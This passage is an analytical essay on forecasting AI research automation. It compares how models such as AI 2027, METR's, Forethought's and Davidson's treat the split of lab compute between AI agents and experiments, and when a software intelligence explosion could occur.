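The 2026 updates mostly changed other parts of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the evidence on how soon AI will automate coding, using newer data on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, but did not change the allocation of compute. The August update added a simulation of the leading AI's training run, because a lab has to train an AI before it can benefit from better training software. This slows the predicted takeoff somewhat and lets the forecasters estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

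Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimate of the gap between median and top taste from 3.7 to 4 because of new evidence on taste. For the same reason, he assumed that AI taste improves about a tenth faster as effective compute grows. The forecast still used the December 2025 projections of compute and human labour, and another forecaster noted that his expectations for AI investment had risen since then. More investment could increase the number of chips for every use, but with constant percentages it can't change how they are split between agents and experiments.

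### Cobb-Douglas without a split

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. In slightly changed notation, the speed at which software efficiency S improves is

[H ÷ (1 − f)]^m × C^n × S^(1−β)

where H is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. People do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the whole staff works on the remaining tenth, so those tasks get ten times as much labour.

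In this model, METR assumes that agents finish their tasks so much faster than people that human labour is always the bottleneck. All of the lab's compute is available to run agents, and the same compute is counted again as C in the term for compute's direct contribution to research. This double counting matters little if a few chips are enough to keep the agents ahead of the staff. But if the agents need a large share of the lab's chips, the model overstates how much compute is left for experiments.

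METR's model doesn't split compute between agents and experiments, but its exponents suggest a split. If agents supplied all the labour and had to share chips with experiments, the best allocation would give them a share of research compute equal to labour's share of the two exponents, m ÷ (m + n), which is 12 to 35 percent. AI 2027's final 15 percent falls inside that range. This is weak support for Dean's split, because Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses from other timelines models and from asking around.

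Kwa defends using Cobb-Douglas against Lifland's objection that it predicts infinitely fast progress for a lab with infinite compute and constant labour. Kwa doesn't find very fast progress so implausible in that case, and thinks infinite compute might speed up research by 100 to 1,000 times. He adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 during the period he models, so the choice of function makes little difference.

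That second reply works better at the lower end of his range. At α = 0.5, switching from ρ = −0.155 to Cobb-Douglas makes research 11 percent faster when labour has grown tenfold relative to compute, but 50 percent faster at a hundredfold.

In the model's trajectories where automation is nearly complete by about 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. In those that take until about 2035, compute per coder stays about the same because the supply of chips has more time to grow. Labour's share of the exponents has only a modest effect on the date of 99 percent automation, since both labour and compute grow quickly in every case. The share would matter more in a model with constant compute, where only labour can grow.

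### Davidson's model, GATE and Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which predates the other models here, starts from an estimate of how much compute it takes to train an AI that can automate everything. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much additional effective compute an AI needs to go from doing 20 percent of them to all of them. According to the AI Futures Project's description, experiment compute and the compute that runs the automation are separate inputs, so the model can represent competition between them. A growth equation then converts research input into software efficiency, and later improvements require more input than earlier ones.

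*GATE* follows a similar method but embeds AI research in a model of the whole economy. Investment adds to a stock of effective compute, which the economy uses to train and run AI systems. More automation raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more compute. The model mainly divides compute between training and inference across the economy. Most of that inference does work other than AI research, so its share is not a forecast of how much compute a lab will use to run automated researchers. Both models continue past the full automation of AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that their creators don't claim to model that stage well.

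In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate AI systems that improve their own software without additional hardware. If a lab's hardware and split both stay constant, so does its experiment compute, while the same inference chips support more research labour as software improves. The model can represent the effect of this growing imbalance only through r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

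Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and 58 percent of their draws start there because the distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale. At the median, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.8 times as much research as the last. Progress stops accelerating when that figure reaches two, so a moderate penalty for scarce experiments could change the outcome. The Forethought note on compute bottlenecks examines such a penalty separately.

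The simulation also converts every improvement in AI into more parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than research taste, and the choice of unit affects the best split. Suppose a new model is ten times better at choosing experiments. If that counts as ten times as many workers, and workers and experiments are complements, the lab should move chips from agents to experiments. If it counts as taste, which multiplies the output of both, the best split stays the same.

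### A ratio of five to one

One commenter in a forum discussion estimated that by the time AI does much of the research, a lab will probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and that the ratio could be much higher if the AI systems don't need long reasoning. In the commenter's example, each researcher uses 2,000 GPUs all year, which costs about $35 million at $2 per GPU-hour, far more than running the model that does the researcher's work.

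If the researcher in the example were a single inexpensive agent, the ratio of experiment spending to inference spending would be much higher than five to one. Two thousand GPUs cost $4,000 an hour, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' August study cost about $4 an hour in tokens, so the ratio would be about 1,000 to one. At five to one, $4,000 an hour of experiments would be paired with $800 an hour of inference, enough to run about 200 of those agents.

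A lab can give each researcher 2,000 GPUs only if it has few researchers. Doing so for AI 2027's 600,000 copies would take 1.2 billion H100-equivalents, 12 times the world's stock in Dean's projection for the end of 2027. The 5.3 million H100-equivalents that the lab uses for experiments would be enough for about 2,600 researchers. The example therefore fits a lab with a few thousand people or very capable agents better than one with hundreds of thousands of copies. The ratio of five to one doesn't depend on the example, and Dean's shares pass it only in the last quarter of 2027, when they reach 5.8 to one, up from 1.5 to one in 2026.

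| Model or estimate | Treatment of the split | Main figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dean, for AI 2027 | Shares by judgement for each period | Experiments rise from 4% to 35% of all compute, agents from 1% to 6% |
| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | Constant percentages for training, experiments and automated coders | ρ ≈ −0.155, with exponents of 0.65 for experiment compute and 0.5 for coding labour |
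| METR | No split, because agents are never scarce | Labour's share of the exponents is 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Separate inputs for experiments and automation | Forecasts the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks automated |
| *GATE* | Training and inference across the whole economy | No direct equivalent of the research split |
| Forethought simulation | Hardware stays constant while software improves | r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
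| Forum estimate | Ratio by judgement | Experiments cost at least 5 times as much as inference |

### Would AI 2027's lab gain from more agents?

At the end of 2027, Dean's lab uses 6 percent of its compute for agents and 35 percent for experiments. If it shifted 6 percentage points from experiments to agents, making the shares 12 and 29 percent, labour would double and experiment compute would fall by 17 percent.

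Under Cobb-Douglas, the existing split is best only if labour's exponent is 6 ÷ 41, or about 0.15. If the exponent were 0.5, the change would multiply research output by

2^0.5 × (29 ÷ 35)^0.5 = 1.29

and the lab would be doing research 29 percent faster. One more chip for agents would initially be worth as much as 5.8 more chips for experiments. An even split, with 20.5 percent of the lab's compute on each side, would raise output by 41 percent.

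The next table shows the same calculation under other assumptions. The exponents for labour and experiments add up to 1 in every row except the last two.

| Assumption | Agents' best share of research compute | Effect of doubling the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour exponent 0.12, the low end of METR's range | 12% | −8% |
| Labour exponent 0.15 | 15% | −5% |
| Labour exponent 0.35, the high end of METR's range | 35% | +13% |
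| Labour exponent 0.5 | 50% | +29% |
| Exponent 0.5 for each, with a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.5 on labour | 33% | +8% |
| AI Futures Model's equation, with agents 1,000 times as productive | 32% | +6.5% |

Doubling the agents helps whenever labour's exponent is above about 0.21. The earlier estimate from researchers' salaries would put the exponent near 0.33, in which case the lab would gain about 11 percent. That estimate describes human researchers and the cost of developing particular models, so it can't settle the exponent for a lab of agents. Still, it suggests that Dean's lab has somewhat too few agents.

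The last row uses the same assumptions as the earlier test of constant shares. On those assumptions, agents should get 32 percent of research compute. AI 2027's split gives them 15 percent, but throughput is only about 6 percent below the maximum. The loss is small because diminishing returns to extra coders and slight complementarity make the throughput curve nearly flat over that range.

Dean's argument that extra agents would run short of experiments implies that research labour and experiments are complements. In that case, the best split depends on how productive the agents have become. At α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, splitting compute 6 to 35 between agents and experiments is best when each chip supplies about 480 times as much research labour as it did when an even split was best. At ρ = −0.2, the same split is best at about 39,000 times as much.

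Complementarity could also explain why the split changes so much between 2026 and the end of 2027. Cobb-Douglas can't explain the change with constant exponents because, leaving human labour aside, the 2026 split would be optimal at a labour exponent of 0.4 and the final one at 0.15. With ρ = −0.4, the same shift would be optimal if agents became about 120 times as productive per chip over that period. With ρ = −0.2, they would have to become about 3,500 times as productive.

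Smaller models don't provide gains of that size, since Dean's output of tokens per chip rises only about 1.5-fold during 2027. Most of the improvement would have to come from the agents' ability, as they go from superhuman coders to superintelligence over the same period. Greater ability supports moving chips towards experiments if it mainly means getting more work done per token. But if it mainly means better taste, it raises the value of experiments and agents alike, and Dean's lab would have no reason to cut the agents' share of research compute from 40 percent to 15.

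## When software gains make agents and experiments cheaper at different rates

Better software can let the same chips run more agents and more experiments, but rarely to the same extent. Inference efficiency is the amount of agent work of a given quality that a chip can do. Experiment efficiency is the number of equally informative experiments it can run. If inference efficiency grows much faster than experiment efficiency, a lab has more and more research labour for each experiment, and progress on fixed hardware may slow even as agents need less and less compute.

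### What each technique makes cheaper

| Technique | How it saves compute | Agents | Pretraining experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits, so each token needs less memory traffic | Cheaper | Somewhat cheaper if training also uses fewer bits |
| Caching | Keeps the processed transcript, so the model doesn't process it again at every step | Much cheaper in long sessions | No change |
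| Speculative decoding | A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step | Cheaper | No change |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger one's outputs | Cheaper | No change |
| Better optimizers | Reach the same loss in fewer training steps | Cheaper only if the lab trains a smaller model | Cheaper |
| Better data | Teach the same ability with less text | Cheaper only if the lab trains a smaller model | Cheaper |
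| Efficient architectures | Do less arithmetic for each token | Cheaper | Cheaper |

Caching matters more for agents than for chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found, across eight models and 500 coding problems, that agents' costs come mainly from the text they read rather than the text they write. Architecture and quantization can also reduce costs substantially. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) credits them with bringing inference costs down to about a tenth of the usual level for a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025.

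Better optimizers and training data only indirectly reduce the compute needed to run agents. If a better training method produces the same ability with half the parameters, each agent needs about half the compute. But the lab may instead use the gain to train a more capable model of the original size, and then each agent needs as much compute as before.

Gains in training efficiency reduce the compute an experiment needs only if researchers can shrink the experiment. A better optimizer lets a test reach a given loss with less compute, but a test that has to use a fixed number of parameters and tokens takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu note that the gain cancels out if experiments have to be near-frontier, because better software increases the effective compute of the experiment and the final run by the same factor.

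A lab can avoid this cancellation for a while if it stops making its final models more capable. Suppose its experiment compute is five times what a final training run needs. If training becomes twice as efficient and the target for the final model stays the same, a final run needs half as much compute, so the experiment compute is now ten times that amount.

### Reinforcement learning experiments

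Many inference gains also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning experiments, because the model has to generate attempts at the tasks before it can learn from them. Suppose generation takes 80 percent of such an experiment's compute, and inference becomes ten times as efficient. The experiment then needs 28 percent of its original compute, so the lab can run 3.6 times as many. If the lab splits its experiment compute equally between reinforcement learning and pretraining, and pretraining doesn't benefit, the same set of experiments needs 64 percent of the original compute, so the lab can run only 1.6 times as many.

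Some inference savings don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the attempts used for training normally have to come from the model being trained, so a lab can't just replace it with a distilled copy. But reinforcement learning methods have also improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the compute efficiency of these methods has probably risen substantially since o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models.

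### How fast each side has improved

Published estimates of how quickly inference is becoming more efficient are mostly based on prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared open models to limit the effect of competition, then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

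In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that token prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year at constant capability from January 2025 to July 2026. The figure comes from estimating how posted prices depend on a model's capability. Prices of individual models hardly moved, so the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months, and there was none from January to July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas most estimates that show a faster fall follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

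Cost per completed task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. If the token price falls by 40 percent but a model needs twice as many tokens, the task costs 20 percent more. Zhu, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For each date, they use the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches that level. A September 2026 article from Epoch AI gives the same figure, but Roodman co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

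Zhu's own data don't show that cost per task fell at constant capability, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the first version of the paper in the current one. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. They cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

Training estimates measure compute directly. Tadepalli reports that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared generations of Meta's LLaMA models and estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of five each year.

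| Source | What improved | Period or data | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | Frontier models, several benchmarks | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithmic part of that price, on science questions | Open models, April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
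| Emberson and Roodman | Cost per task by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for equal text prediction | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | LLaMA generations | 5-fold (2 to 10) |

The brackets contain 90 or 95 percent intervals.

### Why the gap can't be read from these rates

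A price can fall without any change in the compute used, because a company may accept a lower margin to win customers or chips may get cheaper. According to Tadepalli, hardware accounts for about a 1.3-fold fall in benchmark prices each year. Combined with a 3-fold algorithmic gain, that explains about a 4-fold fall, which leaves the rest of the 5- to 10-fold fall to competition and other causes. Posted prices also leave out private discounts, so Zhu can't determine whether customers' actual prices fell faster or slower.

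Some of the inference gain also comes from using more compute in training, through distillation and longer training runs. The agents then need less compute to run, but the lab has trained them on chips that could have run experiments. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats the pace of algorithmic progress in inference as an open question and uses price trends only for a rough estimate.

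For these reasons, subtracting a training rate from a price trend doesn't give the gap between the rates of improvement for experiments and agents. Even the two best-matched series are hard to compare. Algorithmic progress cut inference prices 3.2-fold a year and the compute needed for pretraining 2.7-fold, which suggests that inference improved about 20 percent a year faster. But the inference series covers open models over 19 months, while the pretraining series covers the previous decade and holds a different kind of performance constant. Both series also include gains from better architectures.

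Pretraining rates may also overstate the gain for small experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' retraining study, most of the improvement came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Tadepalli calculates that the part that helps at every scale is only about 9 percent a year. The LLaMA estimate assumes equal gains at every scale because Ho, Denain and colleagues lacked the data to test that assumption.

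Fixed-capability rates also don't show what a lab's agents cost, because labs keep switching to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year as models grew and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly avoids this problem by measuring the longest tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The fractions range from 1/4 to 1/32.

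### If software multiplies only labour

The difference in rates matters most for whether progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu model this with the equation

dA/dt = c × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and c is a constant. F is the CES function that combines experiment compute K with research labour L. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, which here applies to all of F. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, constant research effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort, and if it is above 1, each takes less.

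Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips for agents and for experiments stays constant. Better software increases the number of agents but leaves K unchanged. Once agents greatly outnumber people, L grows in proportion to A. If F then grows as A^m, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency is proportional to A^(φ + λm − 1), so it keeps rising only if φ + λm is above 1. This gives three conditions for an explosion:

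| Experiments and labour | Eventual growth of F | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complements (σ < 1) | Stops at a ceiling, so m = 0 | φ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | m = 1 − α | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | m = 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for complements, φ above 1, implausible because even a constant staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

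The other two conditions are easier to compare with published estimates when written in terms of r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), the returns to software research in Forethought's simulation. For substitutes, the condition is r > 1, which Forethought's median of 1.2 meets. For Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5, r must exceed 2, so 1.2 is too low.

### Davidson's reply

In the comments on the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, Davidson objected that better software helps experiments too. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to F double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion then becomes φ + λ > 1 even when the inputs are complements. Without a parallelization penalty, φ only has to be above zero. Davidson added that the explosion would first be in efficiency, which the lab could then use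 to develop more intelligent systems.

Another participant doubted that the two kinds of efficiency would improve together, because experiments probably use mostly training compute while agents use mostly inference. But they acknowledged that experiments may use more inference as they shift towards producing data. Someone else suggested that algorithms that improve at every scale should reduce the compute that experiments and agents need by roughly the same proportion.

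Davidson agreed that the rates could differ and proposed a separate growth equation, with its own φ, for each kind of efficiency. The participants worked out that if agents and experiments are complements, an explosion then requires φ + λ > 1 for both kinds, except in the implausible case where agent efficiency has a φ above 1. Complementarity therefore prevents an explosion only if the returns for one kind of efficiency are too low to meet this condition.

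Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 during the exchange, after one of them adjusted the price of compute for software efficiency that doubles every eight months.

### When experiments improve more slowly than agents

The commenters treated the two growth rates separately. The same equations also give a condition that depends on the gap between the rates, though this derivation is new. Let A now stand for inference efficiency, and suppose experiment efficiency grows as A^θ. If θ is 0.5, experiments become 10 times as efficient when agents become 100 times as efficient. The effective inputs are K × A^θ and I × A, where I is the compute for agents.

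If θ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, experiments grow more slowly and eventually determine how fast F can grow. F then grows as A^θ, so m = θ and the condition is

φ + λθ > 1

This condition matches Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements at θ = 0 and Davidson's at θ = 1. For φ below 1, it is equivalent to r × θ > 1, so if returns r are 1.2, θ must exceed about 0.83. Under Cobb-Douglas, F grows as A^(1 − α + αθ), which lowers the required θ. If agents and experiments are substitutes, θ doesn't matter.

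The table applies this to several estimates of returns that Tadepalli lists, with α = 0.5 for Cobb-Douglas. The second row uses Tadepalli's own estimate.

| Returns r | Basis | Lowest θ, complements | Lowest θ, Cobb-Douglas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | None up to 1 | None up to 1 |
| 1.07 | Mainly inference prices | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | Computer vision, Forethought | 0.83 | 0.67 |
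| 1.89 | Language models | 0.53 | 0.06 |

These thresholds treat r as the returns for inference efficiency, but Forethought's value of 1.2 comes from training efficiency. If experiments benefit fully from training gains, 1.2 already describes the slower input, and because it is above 1, the condition for complements holds even if agents improve much faster. For instance, the forum user deep suggests in *All of deep's Comments + Replies* that research labour may grow roughly as the square of algorithmic efficiency. If so, and if experiment efficiency grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, θ is only 0.5, but the returns for labour are 2.4, so θ times those returns is still 1.2.

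So a low θ prevents an explosion only if it comes from slow gains in experiment efficiency, not just from unusually fast gains in agent efficiency. Experiment efficiency might improve slowly if better algorithms help small runs little, or if labs have to keep enlarging those runs as final runs grow. If experiments have to stay near frontier scale and the lab uses every gain to train better models, θ is effectively zero.

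The condition also describes the long run, which may be far away. Suppose r is 1.2, θ is 0.75, α is 0.5, and agents do all the research with a constant split of chips. The condition for complements fails, since 1.2 × 0.75 is 0.9. But at the start, labour contributes half of the growth in F, so F grows as A^0.875 and progress accelerates. Acceleration stops only after inference efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.4, or a million-fold at ρ = −0.2. Gradually moving chips towards experiments would delay that point further. If θ is 0.5 instead, progress slows from the start.

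### Tadepalli's estimate

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper estimates whether recent progress is fast enough for an explosion, but its model has a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only humans can do. For an explosion, efficiency, meaning research output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, must grow fast enough to keep adding labour. Capability, meaning the share of tasks AI can do, must also grow fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't limit overall progress.

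For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of algorithmic progress and gives half the weight to the inference figure of 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to two estimates for training language models and one for computer vision. The result is growth of 0.92 a year in logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at leading labs grew by 0.86 in the same units, so the efficiency returns are

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

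with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete half the time. To convert growth in the horizon into growth in the share of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli makes assumptions about how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In the baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Counting only the horizon growth due to software, the estimated capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

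An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which they did in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the input ranges. Tadepalli cautions that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

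The historical data behind such estimates are weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that estimates of returns for several fields fall on both sides of 1. They point out that counts of papers or of a lab's own staff leave out ideas from elsewhere, and that measures of software progress often assume a constant rate.

Tadepalli's paper states that its model leaves out experiment compute. In the historical data, experiment compute grew along with staff, and it probably produced some of the progress that the main calculation attributes to labour. Counting both labour and compute as research inputs, with about two thirds of the weight on compute, raises input growth from 0.86 to 1.15. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of the range. Using it in the baseline would lower the efficiency returns to 0.8, so progress would slow down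 even if software helped experiments as much as agents.

The θ condition gives a rough idea of how much a separate experiment bottleneck could matter. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 percent of Tadepalli's draws. If experiments are complements and improve more slowly than agents, returns must exceed 1 ÷ θ instead. A lognormal distribution fitted to the published median and interval implies that about 41 percent of draws would pass at θ = 0.85 and about 8 percent at θ = 0.5. Some of those draws would still fail the capability condition.

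## Whether the fixed total caps the speedup

By Dean's figures for the end of 2027, doubling the agents' share of a lab's compute from 6 to 12 percent would take away about a sixth of the chips used for experiments, a modest loss for twice as many automated researchers. The loss at other labs would depend mainly on how much of their compute the agents already use.

### What doubling the agents costs

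If agents use a share s of research compute, doubling the number of agents takes a fraction s ÷ (1 − s) of the compute that runs experiments. The table shows this loss and the resulting change in the pace of research, using the Cobb-Douglas function with a weight on experiments (α) of 0.5 or 0.67. The 0.67 comes from the earlier estimate based on researchers' salaries. If the extra agents needed no chips, doubling the number of agents would speed up research by 41 percent at α = 0.5 and 26 percent at α = 0.67.

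| Agents' share of research compute | Experiment compute lost | Change in pace, α = 0.5 | Change in pace, α = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2% | +40% | +24% |
| 6% (OpenAI, August 2026) | 6% | +37% | +21% |
| 15% (AI 2027, end of 2027) | 17% | +29% | +11% |
| 24% (OpenAI, October 2026) | 32% | +17% | −2% |
| 33% | 50% | 0% | −21% |
| 40% (AI 2027, 2026) | 67% | −18% | −39% |

The OpenAI rows assume 3,000 researchers and use the middle estimates from OpenAI's published agent use. The October row also relies on a single press figure, so it could easily be too high. Still, it suggests displacement can go from negligible to serious within a few months.

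Agents that use more compute for the same work have the same effect. Suppose the agents in Dean's lab needed three times as many tokens because they reasoned for longer. They would use 18 percent of the lab's compute, leaving 23 percent for experiments, and doubling the number of agents would take 78 percent of the experiments' share. If they needed ten times as many tokens, they would use 60 percent of the lab's compute, more than Dean assigns to all research.

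OpenAI's agents may have started using more compute per token. In the six months in which coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold, OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work, compute per token would have risen at least 4.5-fold, perhaps because the models were larger. But the token count may include other departments, so the true increase could be quite different.

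Small experiments also make displacement worse. In Chen and colleagues' August search, the whole experiment budget would have been enough to run only about a third more agents.

### What free agents would add

If Dean's lab could run its agents without any chips, the 6 percent of compute they use would go to experiments, whose share would rise from 35 to 41 percent. With the same number of agents, this 17 percent increase in experiment compute would speed up research by about 8 percent at α = 0.5.

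The ceiling would also rise by 17 percent, from 32 to 37 or from 5.7 to 6.6, because the pace of research is proportional to experiment compute when labour is unlimited and complements experiments. Most of the limit would remain even if agents used no compute, so a shortage of experiments is a much larger obstacle in this lab than the chips that agents occupy.

The result is different for a lab whose agents use half of its research compute. If the agents needed no compute, the lab could run twice as many experiments, and its maximum speedup would double. But the lab can also recover chips gradually as inference becomes more efficient, by running the same number of agents on less hardware.

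### Chips from customers and training runs

A lab can raise the ceiling by moving compute into experiments from its other uses. In Dean's projection, experiments grow from 4 percent of the lab's compute in 2024 to 35 percent at the end of 2027, an almost ninefold gain on top of the growth in chips. The lab couldn't repeat that gain, because going from 35 percent to 100 percent would increase experiment compute by less than a factor of three.

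The ninefold gain also depends on Dean's starting point, which is doubtful because Epoch AI's estimates suggest that experiments already took at least 29 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Going from 29 to 35 percent is a 1.2-fold gain. Dean's projected growth in chips would provide that in under two months, while a ninefold gain would take 21 months.

A ninefold increase in experiments makes research nine times as fast only if labour is so abundant that the lab is at its ceiling. With labour unchanged and α = 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas function gives a threefold speedup. The AI Futures Model applies a penalty to experiment compute, so even with unlimited coding labour, the ninefold increase would raise experiment throughput only 4.1-fold.

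Over time, diminishing returns use up the gain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software efficiency, E is research labour and β measures how much harder improvements become. They average estimates from three fields to get β = 1.01 and λ = 1.40. At that β, making research permanently three times as productive eventually leaves software about three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency normally triples every year, the whole reallocation is worth about one year of progress. It would be worth more if the better software also did more of the research.

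Dean's lab gives up some revenue by using a smaller share of its compute to serve customers. At the end of 2027, it has 15 million H100-equivalents and uses 13 percent of them, or about 2 million, to serve customers. At the 2026 share of 28 percent, it could use 4.2 million. If demand exceeded capacity, as it does at OpenAI, the lab would be turning away paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment funds most of labs' spending, so lower revenue need not reduce their compute immediately. But if investors lose confidence, the lab could have fewer chips for everything, including experiments.

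A lab that moves compute into automated research also has less left for training runs. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From past models, they estimate that halving training compute lowers a model's score by about 4.5 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

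Better software may never make up for a smaller training run. Suppose a lab cuts training from 40 to 20 percent of its compute and raises experiments from 15 to 35 percent. Research becomes 1.5 times as fast at α = 0.5, but at β = 1.01 software ends up only about 1.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The lab would need a twofold gain to offset the halved training compute, so its models would have about a quarter less effective compute. The lab could still end up ahead eventually if the better software also did enough of the research to increase the gain, but a lab that needs a better model next quarter would be worse off.

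### How forecasters reach different answers

| Source | Prediction | Treatment of experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI writers | Acceleration ends before efficiency has improved tenfold | Complements, with σ = 0.7 borrowed from manufacturing |
| Davidson, for Forethought | 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware | Slight complements, with several ways to save compute |
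| Forethought's simulation | About 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year, and 20% for ten | Constant compute, σ = 1 |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three | Slight complements, growing compute, better research taste |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress ten times as fast about 1.5 years after full automation | No limit from experiments |

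Most of these predictions describe what happens after AI can do all AI research, or at least all the coding, so they aren't forecasts for a particular year. In a METR pilot study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters instead estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. In August 2025, the median expert put it at 20 percent and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, at 8 percent.

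Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure how the Epoch AI writers had arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". Their conclusion follows if experiments never come to need less compute. Forethought's simulation uses median returns r of 1.2, and progress accelerates only while r is above 1. At σ = 0.7, extra labour contributes less as labour becomes more abundant. Starting from α = 0.5, a 2.2-fold increase in agent efficiency is enough to bring r below 1, and a tenfold increase brings it to 0.65.

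Forethought's median r of 1.2 already accounts for labour's limited contribution. Its simulation gives labour and experiments equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, and r is the return after it has been halved to reflect that weight. The 1.2 should therefore be compared with a threshold of 1, even when experiment compute is held constant. The threshold of 2 applies to returns before they are halved.

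The simulation starts by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. With a parallelization exponent of 0.6 applied to the number of copies, labour grows 231-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas function gives a 15-fold speedup. Davidson and Houlden also used several surveys, which gave 10-fold to 28-fold speedups in software progress. They chose a more cautious median of 8-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 32-fold.

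Replacing Cobb-Douglas with a CES function has a modest effect on this first jump but a large effect on what follows.

| ρ | First speedup from 231 times the labour | r after the first speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| −0.43 (σ = 0.7) | 4.1 | 0.2 |

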